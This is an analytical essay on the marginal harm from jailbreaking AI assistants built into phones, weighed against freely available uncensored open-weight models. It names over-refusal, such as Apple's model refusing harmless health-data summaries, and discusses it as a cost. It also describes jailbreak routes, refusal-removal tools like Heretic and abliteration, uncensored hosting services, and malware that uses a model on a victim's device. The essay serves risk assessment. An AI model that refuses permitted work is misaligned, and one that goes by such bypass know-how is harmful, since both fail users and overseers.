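Abusive messages and simple scam texts, such as fake delivery notices, are only a few sentences long and don't have to be accurate. The sender can tell at a glance whether they will work. Writing them is similar to the short rewriting tasks that phone assistants routinely do, and a stronger model would do it little better.

Most people who want to send scam messages can already write them. A jailbroken model helps more if they are writing in a language they speak badly or want hundreds of slightly different versions. According to Google's developer page on Gemma 4, E2B writes 52 tokens, or pieces of words, per second on a Samsung S26 Ultra. A 100-word message takes about 130 tokens, so the phone could produce one every two and a half seconds. Finding victims and sending the messages would take far longer than writing them. A scam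 that involves weeks of conversation with a victim or research into a particular company needs a much more capable model.

Weapons that could kill many people are at the other extreme, and a model that gets three quarters of medical exam questions right is a poor guide to making them. The work has many steps, most of which have to be right, and a beginner often can't tell whether an instruction is wrong. In a laboratory, an error can take days to show, and the result may not reveal which step caused it.

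Hacking falls somewhere in between. A program that doesn't work usually fails straight away and often gives an error message, which the user can paste back into the model. Wrong answers are therefore less of a setback for a would-be hacker than for someone in a laboratory, and a small model that succeeds half the time could still be useful for short scripts. Breaking into a well-defended network requires extended planning, and the small models in AgentFloor almost always failed at that.

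### Do trials with larger models set a ceiling?

Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of how much a jailbroken phone model helps people do something dangerous, but there are trials with much larger models. If the best models barely help beginners in a laboratory, a far weaker one should help even less, so the results for large models should set an upper limit on the uplift from small ones.

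*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an early pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes in total. The paper reports three successes in total for the other group but describes only two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the trial cannot establish an upper limit on how much AI helps, and Romero-Severson and colleagues present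 it mainly as practice for better studies.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much larger trial. The researchers gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better on some intermediate measures, such as growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

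The trial's upper limit for AI's effect is the top of that range, where AI more than doubles the chance of success. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. They calculated that with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

Trials of written and computer-based tasks suggest a higher upper limit on how much a small model could help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with little biology experience answered difficult questions and did design and coding tasks on a computer, sometimes with up to 13 hours for a task. Access to leading models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling their odds of being right. On three of the four tests with expert scores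 for comparison, novices with these models did better than experts who used only the internet. A small model could therefore help much less than a leading one and still be useful for written work.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the study, 527 people with limited scientific training wrote attack plans with or without an unreleased model, and experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. The model met Amazon's criteria for material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon then added safeguards and found that the model no longer met the criteria. One model's uplift can evidently differ a lot between fields, so a null result in biology is weak evidence about the others.

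Gupta and colleagues list an earlier Anthropic trial that gives some direct support for the idea that weaker models help less. Plans for acquiring biological weapons improved 2.53-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold with the less capable Sonnet 4, though each group had only about eight to ten people.

Using a weaker model might reduce people's performance less than the difference in the models' test scores suggests, though, because people may not get everything a strong model can offer. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the models working alone often outscored the people using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492 alone, while the people with AI averaged 0.253.

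The argument will also stop applying once small models become more capable than the models used in the trial. It still holds for now, because Hong and colleagues' participants could use GPT-5 during the trial's last two weeks, and Gemma 4 E4B scores below GPT-5 in every tier of AgentFloor. It has never applied to scams or harassment, which none of these trials measured.

For hands-on biology, a jailbroken phone model probably gives a beginner less improvement over the internet alone than the 2.6-fold at the top of Hong and colleagues' range, and quite possibly none. Someone who could also download a stronger model would gain even less from the phone model.

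### Confident wrong answers

Small models state wrong answers as confidently as correct ones. In Android Authority's *I tested Google’s upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026), the older Gemini Nano 3 solved 3x + 27 = 48 as x = 8 (the answer is 7), and early versions of both Nano 4 models counted two r's in "strawberry". In *Benchmarking Local Language Models for Social Robots using Edge Devices* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model got the highest rating for teaching, 8.5 out of 10, but scored close to random guessing on a standard knowledge test. The rating came from another AI model, so it mostly shows that fluent explanations can impress a reader who isn't checking the facts.

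A model's errors can get in a wrongdoer's way. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents. Participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. While preparing their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues found that a version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because people who are refused know to look elsewhere, while people given a wrong answer may waste effort following it. Participants with AI in their study were overconfident, and were right about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% sure.

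However, this protection is weak. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 83% of AI users tried to verify what the models told them, and a wrongdoer can do the same with a search engine or a second model. Mistakes also do little to stop someone from writing abuse or scams, because accuracy hardly matters for either. A failed attempt to make something dangerous can still injure the maker or their neighbours.

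An ordinary user is more exposed in one respect, because they may act on the first answer they get about medicine doses or cleaning products. Most of that danger exists whether or not anyone jailbreaks the assistant. Jailbreaking adds to it only when the model would otherwise have refused to answer or told the person to see a doctor, and only for people who take the trouble to get round the refusal.

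Using a small model instead of a stronger one therefore lowers a wrongdoer's chance of completing a difficult project, but raises the chance that someone with an innocent question is hurt by a wrong answer. An estimate of marginal harm that counts only deliberate misuse will miss the second effect.

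## The stronger open-weight models already available

The memory on the hardware available to a person mostly determines which stronger models they could use instead of a jailbroken assistant. These range from models that need a rented server to ones that fit on the same phone as the assistant.

### Rented servers

The largest open-weight models are far too big for a home computer. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, takes up about 336 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight. People who want to use a model this large usually rent computing power or pay a company that already runs one.

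The strongest open-weight models are close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight model was four months behind the best closed model. It scored an average of 8 points lower, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

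Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimated the lag for each day. They took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for chance in the test results, they recalculated the scores on many random samples of the data and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. This rule is lenient, and the lag grew from four months to six when they required the open model's score to be strictly higher. They think the true gap is probably larger, because closed developers don't always release their strongest models.

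The lag is longer on tests whose questions are private, by some measures nearly twice as long. Developers can train a model on exercises that closely resemble a public test, which raises its score more than its general ability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, give this as one reason test scores are an imperfect guide to real work. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores higher than Anthropic's closed Fable 5 on their combination of tests, yet they prefer Fable 5 for daily use, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it. Some of the longer lag on private tests may also come from how people run them. To keep the questions secret, testers often avoid the developer's own service and use another company's copy of the model, which can have faults that lower its score.

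The lag in hacking is also somewhat longer than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates it at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, when the best open-weight model for hacking was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months. The model performed about as well as a closed model from four months earlier on short tasks, but only as well as one from seven months earlier on long attacks against simulated networks.

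A difference of a few months in how far open-weight models trail the frontier hardly affects their comparison with a model that runs on a phone, though it matters to companies competing at the frontier. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on Firefox for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Gemma 4 E4B, the larger of the two models behind Gemini Nano 4, fails about half of a set of harder programming problems.

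Companies sell uncensored versions of these large models. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), describes a start-up called Abliteration that launched an uncensored version of GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026, weeks after the original came out. The company promotes it for offensive hacking, among other uses, though the model still refuses requests for sexual material involving children or text about self-harm. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that another company, Venice.ai, charges $0.20 per million input tokens (roughly 770,000 words) for its own uncensored model. Customers need no special hardware to use it.

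### A gaming computer or a laptop

A gaming computer costs more at the start, but no company can see the user's requests or cut off access. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on a single top-end gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. One of these models, Qwen3-30B-A3B from July 2025, scored 53 on an index that combines several tests, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests.

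Newer models seem to fit the same range. Gemma 4 31B came out in April 2026 and takes up about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, roughly half the card's memory. Google reports that it scored 84.3% on graduate-level science questions, close to the 85% that Epoch AI lists for GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. On the Epoch AI capabilities index, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from February 2026 scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, a closed model from August 2025. But OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April 2025, so the lag behind the best closed model was at least ten months.

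Most laptops have less memory to spare, but they can run models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which take up 1.5 to 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. 10a Labs found that 41% of the uncensored models and related files on Hugging Face were in this parameter range. A free program called Ollama can download and start one of these models with a single command. Many of them are only slightly larger than a phone's model, though, and the older ones may be no better than Gemini Nano 4.

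Stronger compression now lets laptops and even phones run bigger models. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes two compressed versions of Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model that normally needs 54 gigabytes. The laptop version takes up 5.9 gigabytes and the phone version 3.9.

### The same phone

Owners of a new Android phone can download a model very close to the one it came with. Google released the weights of Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, the basis of Gemini Nano 4, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone* gives their compressed sizes as about 1.3 and 2.5 gigabytes, small enough for phones with 6 and 8 gigabytes of memory. Google's AI Edge Gallery app, which runs them on Android phones and iPhones, was the fourth most downloaded free productivity app in Apple's App Store soon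 after Gemma 4 came out.

The versions of Gemma 4 in Google's app still have their safety tuning, but other people removed it from copies of the models within days of their release on 2 April 2026. In June, Hugging Face listed an uncensored copy of E4B that its uploader had last updated on 6 April. It had 437,000 downloads, but that count can include repeated and automated downloads, so the number of people who downloaded it is probably smaller. Ollama offered uncensored copies of both E2B and E4B.

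Someone who uncensors Gemini Nano 4 therefore gets little that they couldn't get by downloading Gemma 4. The two models may differ, because Google could have trained the phone's version further, but according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year*, code written for Gemma 4 will work on Gemini Nano 4 without changes. Gemma 4 is the better option for misuse because it needs no jailbreak and avoids any filters that Android places around its own model, while the built-in model's main advantage is that it is already installed.

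Apple's case is less direct because nobody can download the weights of its current model. An iPhone owner can still run other models, including the small Gemma 4 models and, on the most expensive phones, Bonsai 27B.

PrismML fits a 27-billion-parameter model on a phone by restricting each weight to −1 or +1, which takes one bit. Each group of weights also shares a 16-bit scale factor, which raises the average to 1.125 bits per weight. At that average, the weights take up about 3.8 gigabytes, close to the 3.9 that PrismML reports. An app can use only about 6 of the iPhone 17 Pro's 12 gigabytes of memory, so the model fits with some room left for the text it is processing. The laptop version also allows weights of 0, which raises the average to 1.71 bits.

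Compression on this scale costs some quality. PrismML compared both versions with the original on 15 tests:

| Type of test | Original (54 GB) | Laptop version (5.9 GB) | Phone version (3.9 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Using tools | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
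| Understanding images | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |
| All 15 tests | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

The phone version keeps about 90% of the original's overall score. It loses only 3.6 points in mathematics but 14 in tool use, and a model must use tools well to carry out long projects by itself. PrismML describes the loss in tool use as "a few points", which understates it even for the laptop version.

The phone version still looks much stronger than Gemini Nano 4, at least in mathematics. Its score of 91.7 covers four tests, including the AIME 2026 competition. If that score is a simple average, the model must have scored at least about 67% on AIME 2026, even with perfect scores on the other three, compared with 42.5% for Gemma 4 E4B.

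These figures come from PrismML itself, mostly from public tests, so they warrant some caution. They also don't show how pleasant the model is to use on a phone. PrismML's iPhone demonstration loaded the image data in advance, so it didn't show the full wait. Bonsai 27B probably keeps many of the refusals of the model it came from. Anyone who removed them by ablation would have to compress the model again, because its weights would no longer be −1 or +1. Most people would find a jailbreak easier, and it would at least not have to get past Apple's filters.

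### How many uncensored copies there are

The best count with a stated date range comes from 10a Labs, which searched Hugging Face for uncensored models and related files published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Keyword searches and a check of known uploaders' accounts found 17,727 candidates, which an AI classifier narrowed to 12,360 relevant repositories. These included 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies of them, 547 blends of several models, and 178 datasets. The number of separately made models is closer to 3,500 than to 12,000.

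*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a figure of more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", another word for ablated. Counting tags misses untagged models, and 10a Labs didn't rely on tags, so the July figure doesn't show that the number fell after March.

The supply of uncensored models has grown quickly since late 2025, when a free tool called Heretic let people remove a model's refusals with one typed command. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before its release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. Popular models get many uncensored versions. Özcan and colleagues report hundreds for OpenAI's gpt-oss alone.

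The models would be hard to take down because copies are spread across many accounts and more than one site. In October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had marketed it for offensive hacking. A month later, Stokel-Walker found another uncensored GLM-5.3 from the same uploader still on the site, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it.

A single user needs only one good model that runs on their hardware, so the four-thousandth uncensored model gives them almost nothing that the first few hundred didn't. But the large number of copies makes it unlikely that uncensored models will disappear from the baseline.

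### Open models that answer without uncensoring

Models answer some dangerous questions without anyone removing their safeguards. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 52 models refused 398 hazardous biology requests written by specialists with doctorates. Of the requests, 249 cover the most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens, and 149 cover research that has legitimate uses but could also help an attacker. The researchers put each request to each model ten times, without jailbreaks.

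A model's score is the average share of requests it refused, including any the developer's filters blocked. The paper calls this score "compliance", meaning compliance with the safety standard. Three AI models judged the replies by majority vote. A reply counted as an answer if it contained the information requested, even if it was incomplete or came with warnings.

Unmodified open-weight models refused from 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) to 47.1% (gpt-oss-120b) of the requests. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest, refused 33.4%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%, the most of any closed model, but some older closed models refused as rarely as the open ones.

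Marshall and colleagues also looked at "model shopping", in which someone who meets a refusal tries another model. They counted a question as answered if a model refused it in at most six of the ten attempts. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 questions. With six models the total rose to 388, and the other 46 added nothing, because all 52 models consistently refused the remaining ten questions.

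Developers of hosted models can tighten their safeguards after release. Between May and July 2026, the refusal rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, apparently because of new filters on the service. But someone who has already downloaded DeepSeek-V3.1 can keep using it unchanged.

The share of answered requests counts wrong protocols as well as correct ones, so Marshall and colleagues treat it as an upper limit on the information a person could get. The smallest open-weight model they tested was gpt-oss-20b, which is too large for most phones, so the results don't show how often Gemma 4 E4B refuses such questions. They do show that a person whose phone assistant refuses a biology question can probably get a reply from a much more capable model by asking it plainly. Jailbreaking the assistant would take more effort and probably produce a worse answer.

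### The case that uncensoring an assistant adds almost nothing

Almost any hardware a person might own, including the phone itself, can run a free model about as capable as the built-in assistant or better, so nobody has to buy a gaming computer. Copies without refusals are easy to find, so nobody has to learn to edit weights either. A person who uses the best model they can run therefore has about the same chance of success whether or not the assistant can be jailbroken, so jailbreaking it gives them almost no uplift.

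The evidence for this is strongest on Android, where the open-weight alternative is nearly the same model as the built-in one. It is a little weaker for Apple because few direct comparisons exist between Apple's model and open ones. But given its small size and Apple's advice about its limits, Apple's model is unlikely to outperform every open model an iPhone can download.

The argument rests on the assumption that people will actually use the alternatives. It also applies only to someone choosing a tool for their own use, since an attacker who takes over the model on a stranger's phone has different reasons for wanting it. If people who would use a stronger model add nothing, the marginal harm per would-be wrongdoer is

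share who would use only the assistant × (chance of success with it − chance with what they would otherwise use) × severity

In the earlier invented example, the 100 people who would have used web search accounted for all 0.3 extra successes. Another thousand uncensored models on Hugging Face would not change this figure unless some of those 100 people started using them.

Many people use uncensored models. In June 2026, Hugging Face listed an uncensored 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6 with 2.77 million downloads. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. But these figures come from people who looked for such a model, so they can't show how many others would never look for one.

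Ease of access seems to matter more than the number of models available, even among programmers. Of the applications that 10a Labs found, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions and only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, as Ollama matured and several months before Heretic increased the number of models. A built-in assistant takes even less effort to use, and habit or the effort of switching could keep some people from ever trying anything else.

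## People who would use only the assistant already on their phone

A free model only helps people who take the trouble to download it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model being available, which happens when its developer publishes it, and being accessible to a particular person, which depends on whether they have the hardware, can work the software and get anything useful out of it. Simple interfaces have brought in large numbers of people from outside the field, and the paper warns that these include people with bad intentions and little technical skill.

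Recent phones can run the small Gemma 4 models, but a person still has to know that uncensored models exist, want one enough to look for it, and set it up. A jailbroken assistant could matter for people who would never get that far.

### The Grok episode

The best evidence that a built-in tool changes what people do comes from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. It estimates that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

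Other software could already make such images. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said the earlier tools were harder to use, reached fewer people and were not built into a major platform as Grok was. On 8 January, X limited image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. Some of the activity may only have moved out of sight, because Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private.

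Grok is only loosely comparable to a phone assistant. It posted its images to a public audience, X's owner had just promoted the feature, and the model ran on powerful servers. Most importantly, users got what they wanted just by asking, whereas a phone assistant usually refuses and would have to be jailbroken first. The episode is good evidence that people use a convenient tool far more than an inconvenient one, but it provides little evidence of how many would go to the trouble of a jailbreak.

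### Which kinds of user it could help

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI describes four types of people who might misuse an open-weight model. The table's last column applies these types to a jailbroken phone assistant, which the framework doesn't cover.

| Type of actor | What they can do, according to Tse and colleagues | What a jailbroken assistant adds for their own use |
|---|---|---|
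| Ordinary users | Run models with existing software, and use published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools | Possibly something, if they would not install another model |
| Skilled developers | Retrain or edit a model on a single server with public tools | Almost nothing, as they can uncensor a stronger model |
| Professional teams | Retrain a model fully and build automated systems around it | Almost nothing |
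| Well-resourced actors | Match a developer's own expertise, data and computing power | Almost nothing |

The remaining group, ordinary users, includes both a fraudster who will spend a weekend setting up a model on a laptop and a 14-year-old who wants a cruel message in the next five minutes. They may have similar technical skill, but only the fraudster is likely to look for a better tool.

Zhang describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Zhang designed the scheme for mass-casualty weapons and hacking, where all six matter. For a phone assistant, time horizon is probably the most useful, because someone acting on impulse is unlikely to compare models first.

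### Two kinds of effort

Suppose each person will put up with a certain amount of trouble, t, to get a harmful answer, including the trouble of finding out how. If uncensoring the assistant takes an amount of trouble a, and getting an uncensored open model takes b, the assistant adds something only for people with

a ≤ t < b

If jailbreaking the phone's assistant takes more effort than setting up an open-weight model, this group is empty, because anyone willing to do the first would also be willing to do the second and could have the better tool. Some of them may still choose the assistant because it is handier, but they end up with a weaker tool.

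| Route | What the person has to do | How long it keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Write a jailbreak for the assistant | Reword requests until one gets past the model and its filters | Often for one conversation |
| Paste someone else's jailbreak | Find the text and copy it | Until an update blocks it |
| Run an uncensored open model | Install a program and download a model file | Indefinitely |
| Use an uncensored chatbot online | Open a website or messaging app, and sometimes pay | Until the service closes |

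Writing a jailbreak is the most demanding of these for most people. Even CyCraft's automated attacker, which kept rewording its requests, usually failed against Apple's system. Running an open model takes much less persistence, and Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes uncensored models as easy to find.

Someone with an internet connection may not need to install anything. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 188 web-based AI applications and found 52 that used uncensored models, many of them for erotic role-play. One, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. 10a Labs found 110 applications on GitHub that mention connecting to Telegram, where people with no technical knowledge can message an uncensored model like any other contact.

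People who look for a jailbreak also tend to hear about open models. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, describes a user on a cybercrime forum who asked how to get around an AI model's guardrails to make scam calls. Another user recommended Heretic, the free tool for removing refusals from open-weight models. Lin and colleagues found experienced users on underground forums giving newcomers scripts and detailed instructions for building their own uncensored chatbots. Someone who can work out a jailbreak can follow instructions like these, and will usually end up with a stronger model that needs no further jailbreaks.

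The built-in assistant can also lose its main advantage, which is that nobody has to install it. Many of its features are buttons for shortening or summarising text, with no place for users to type a request of their own. Someone who has to install an app to get a text box for the built-in model could instead install an app with a different model.

### Jailbreaks that spread as copied text

This argument depends on the assumption that the person who uses a jailbreak also worked it out. A jailbreak is only text, so one skilled person can write it and thousands of others can paste it without understanding why it works. Copying a paragraph from a video caption or a group chat takes less effort than downloading a model. In the terms used above, a falls below b, and some people would use only the assistant. They may never visit the forums where they would learn about a better tool.

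Skilled people can share uncensored open models in the same way, but ordinary users still have to install them. The Grok episode suggests that even this small difference in effort can matter when many people are only mildly interested.

How large this group could become depends on how well copied jailbreaks work, and the evidence is mixed. CyCraft's test of published prompts showed that old jailbreaks copied from the internet mostly fail against Apple's system. RSAC's technique, which was written for that system, usually worked until Apple hardened its defences. A new jailbreak could therefore work for many people for a while, and for longer on phones whose owners put off updates.

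Open-weight models can also become harder for casual users to get or misuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that removing a model from hosting sites creates "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users", though motivated people can still get copies that others have saved or posted elsewhere. They give no figure for how many people this stops. Tse and colleagues similarly judge that the filters some developers publish alongside open weights deter unsophisticated people, even though anyone can switch them off.

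If these judgements are right, they support the objection that many people will not use everything available to them. They also suggest that phone makers would face a problem if hosting sites removed many uncensored models. 10a Labs found that three accounts had produced 52% of the compressed copies of such models on Hugging Face, and one of those accounts has since disappeared from the site along with its models. If many more disappeared, skilled users would still find copies, but casual users would find it harder. Total harm might fall, but a larger share of the remaining casual users would have only their phone's assistant, so its marginal harm would rise.

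### Harms that grow with the number of users

For this group, the harms to worry about are those a small model can cause as easily as a large one. These harms depend more on how many people use the assistant than on what its model can do.

Suicide and self-harm are the most serious risks for this group. IET's *OpenAI reveals data on ChatGPT users showing signs of crisis* reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million people a week, since ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time.

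Nobody has published a similar rate for phone assistants, but a hypothetical calculation shows why the number of users matters. If 1% of the owners of 200 million devices typed personal questions to the built-in model each week, and the rate was the same as ChatGPT's 0.15%, about 3,000 people a week would show such signs (200,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.0015). Only some would ask for anything the assistant refuses, and fewer still would try to get round the refusal. That last group could be tiny, but each case could result in a death.

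A person in crisis is unlikely to look for an uncensored model, and a refusal that comes with a helpline number may interrupt them at an important moment. The usual reply, that the same information is already online, may not address the main danger. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism research consortium, told NPR that the greater worry is a chatbot that encourages its user, especially someone with no other social connections. Hunter was talking about violence, but the concern also applies to self-harm, which makes mainstream chatbots a better comparison than search engines. WYSU notes that parents have accused mainstream chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves, even with guardrails in place.

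Children seem the most likely to use only the assistant already on their phone. A parent who blocks new apps may leave the built-in assistant switched on, and a child usually can't pay for an online service. Children also share tricks with one another, and a copied jailbreak would spread the same way. But a child with an unrestricted browser can reach uncensored chatbots online, so how much harm a jailbroken assistant adds depends heavily on how parents have set up the phone.

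What the assistant can produce limits how much it can help with harassment. Solaiman and colleagues describe apps that put a simple interface on image models. People, including minors, have used these apps to make sexual images of minors. A model that only writes text can't make such images. It can write insults and threats, but most people who want to send those can write them without help. As with scam texts, the assistant adds most when someone wants many messages quickly, though it could also help a sender disguise their writing style.

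Simple fraud is less of a concern than it first appears because it is repetitive. Someone who plans to send 5,000 scam messages can spend an hour setting up a better model, which adds less than a second per message. The people who would use only the assistant on their phone are opportunists who try fraud once or twice. There could be many of them, but each would do little damage.

### Documented cases

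There appears to be no documented case of anyone causing harm with a jailbroken model built into their own phone. There also seem to be no public figures on how many people try to jailbreak one, so any estimate of the assistant-only group is a guess.

Evidence on uncensored models that people run on their own computers is limited. NPR found several accounts on X whose owners said they had used such models to make pornography. A person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building in the United States. Neither example shows whether the model gave correct or useful answers, or whether the person would have managed without it.

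Download counts don't measure how many people seek out open-weight models for misuse. Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, 25 of which had more than a million downloads each. The most popular, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model released without safeguards that many developers use as a starting point for their own work. Most of those downloads probably had nothing to do with misuse.

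The lack of cases is weak evidence that the harm is rare. Phone models are recent, and few people may use them for open-ended conversation. Misuse of an offline model is also harder to discover, since no company has a record of it. Cases involving ChatGPT are discovered partly because OpenAI can look up what a user wrote.

### What offline use removes

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can keep logs, limit each user's requests and close accounts. It can also act when a user seems to be in danger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative. OpenAI may notify this person if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern.

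When a model runs entirely on a phone and the text never leaves it, no human reviewer will see the conversation. A filter on the device can still recognise a worrying request and show a helpline number, but a jailbreak may get past the filter as well.

These protections are imperfect where they exist. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a case in which OpenAI banned a user who later carried out an attack in Canada. OpenAI had not contacted the police because it decided that the violations did not show credible and imminent planning. The attacker opened a second account and kept using the chatbot.

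People who would otherwise run an open-weight model on a laptop or phone don't lose a hosted service's protections by using the built-in assistant, because the open-weight model lacks them too. People who would otherwise have typed the same request into ChatGPT do lose them, and those who never install other models probably fall mostly into this group. This loss comes from running the model offline, so it happens whether or not anyone jailbreaks the assistant. Only the loss of refusals and local warnings counts as harm from the jailbreak itself. Offline use also helps some people who will ask about an embarrassing symptom only if they are sure that no company can read the question.

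### What refusals cost ordinary users

Phone makers could reduce the remaining risk by making their models refuse more often, but this also makes the models less useful to ordinary users. In *Foundation Models*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the developer of a health app reports that Apple's on-device model refused every prompt from the app on the second test version of iOS 27, with the same phone and code as before. The app used the model to summarise each user's own glucose readings and menstrual cycle data, without giving medical advice, and had worked reliably on iOS 26 since early 2026.

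The developer had chosen Apple's more permissive filter setting, and the error message showed that the refusals came from the model itself. The prompts contained words such as "progesterone" and "diabetes", so the developer suspects that the new model reacts to medical vocabulary in general. A second developer reports similar trouble with a journaling app. Both complaints concern unfinished software, and Apple may have fixed the problem before release. They still show how a change to the model can break a working feature for people with no interest in misuse.

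Even an accurate system will refuse many more harmless requests than harmful ones if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and the assistant refuses 90% of these and 1% of the rest. It stops 90 harmful requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, or about 111 legitimate requests for each harmful one. This tradeoff could be worthwhile if some of the 90 come from people in crisis and the other users lose only a few seconds, but it is a bad one if most of the 90 are answered elsewhere and some of the 9,999 come from people trying to understand their own health data.

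Refusals can also send people to other models. Solaiman and colleagues note that refused requests and mistaken filtering discourage people from using a model at all. An app developer who runs into these problems could switch to an open-weight model, which would run on the same phone without Apple's filters. A frustrated user might install an uncensored model, which would then be available for every other purpose too. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, so it is unclear whether stricter refusals on phones would reduce harm overall.

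## Attackers who use the model on someone else's device

A laptop's built-in model is already on the device and connected to the owner's apps and data. An attacker who breaks into the laptop can run a stronger open-weight model on their own computer, but that model isn't installed on the laptop and doesn't have those connections. Free alternatives keep the marginal harm small when people misuse the models on their own phones, but they reduce it less when the attacker is using someone else's device. The baseline in that case is whatever else the attacker could use against the same device.

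An attacker can reach the model in two ways. Malicious software on the device can send it requests, or hostile text in something like an email can steer it while the owner is using it.

### Malicious software that uses a model it finds

Intruders often avoid detection by using trusted programs already on a computer, a technique security specialists call living off the land. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to language models. The researchers, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, built a demonstration program that searches a computer for AI models and has the most capable one write the program's harmful parts. Those parts don't exist until the program runs, so antivirus software has less to recognise in the original file.

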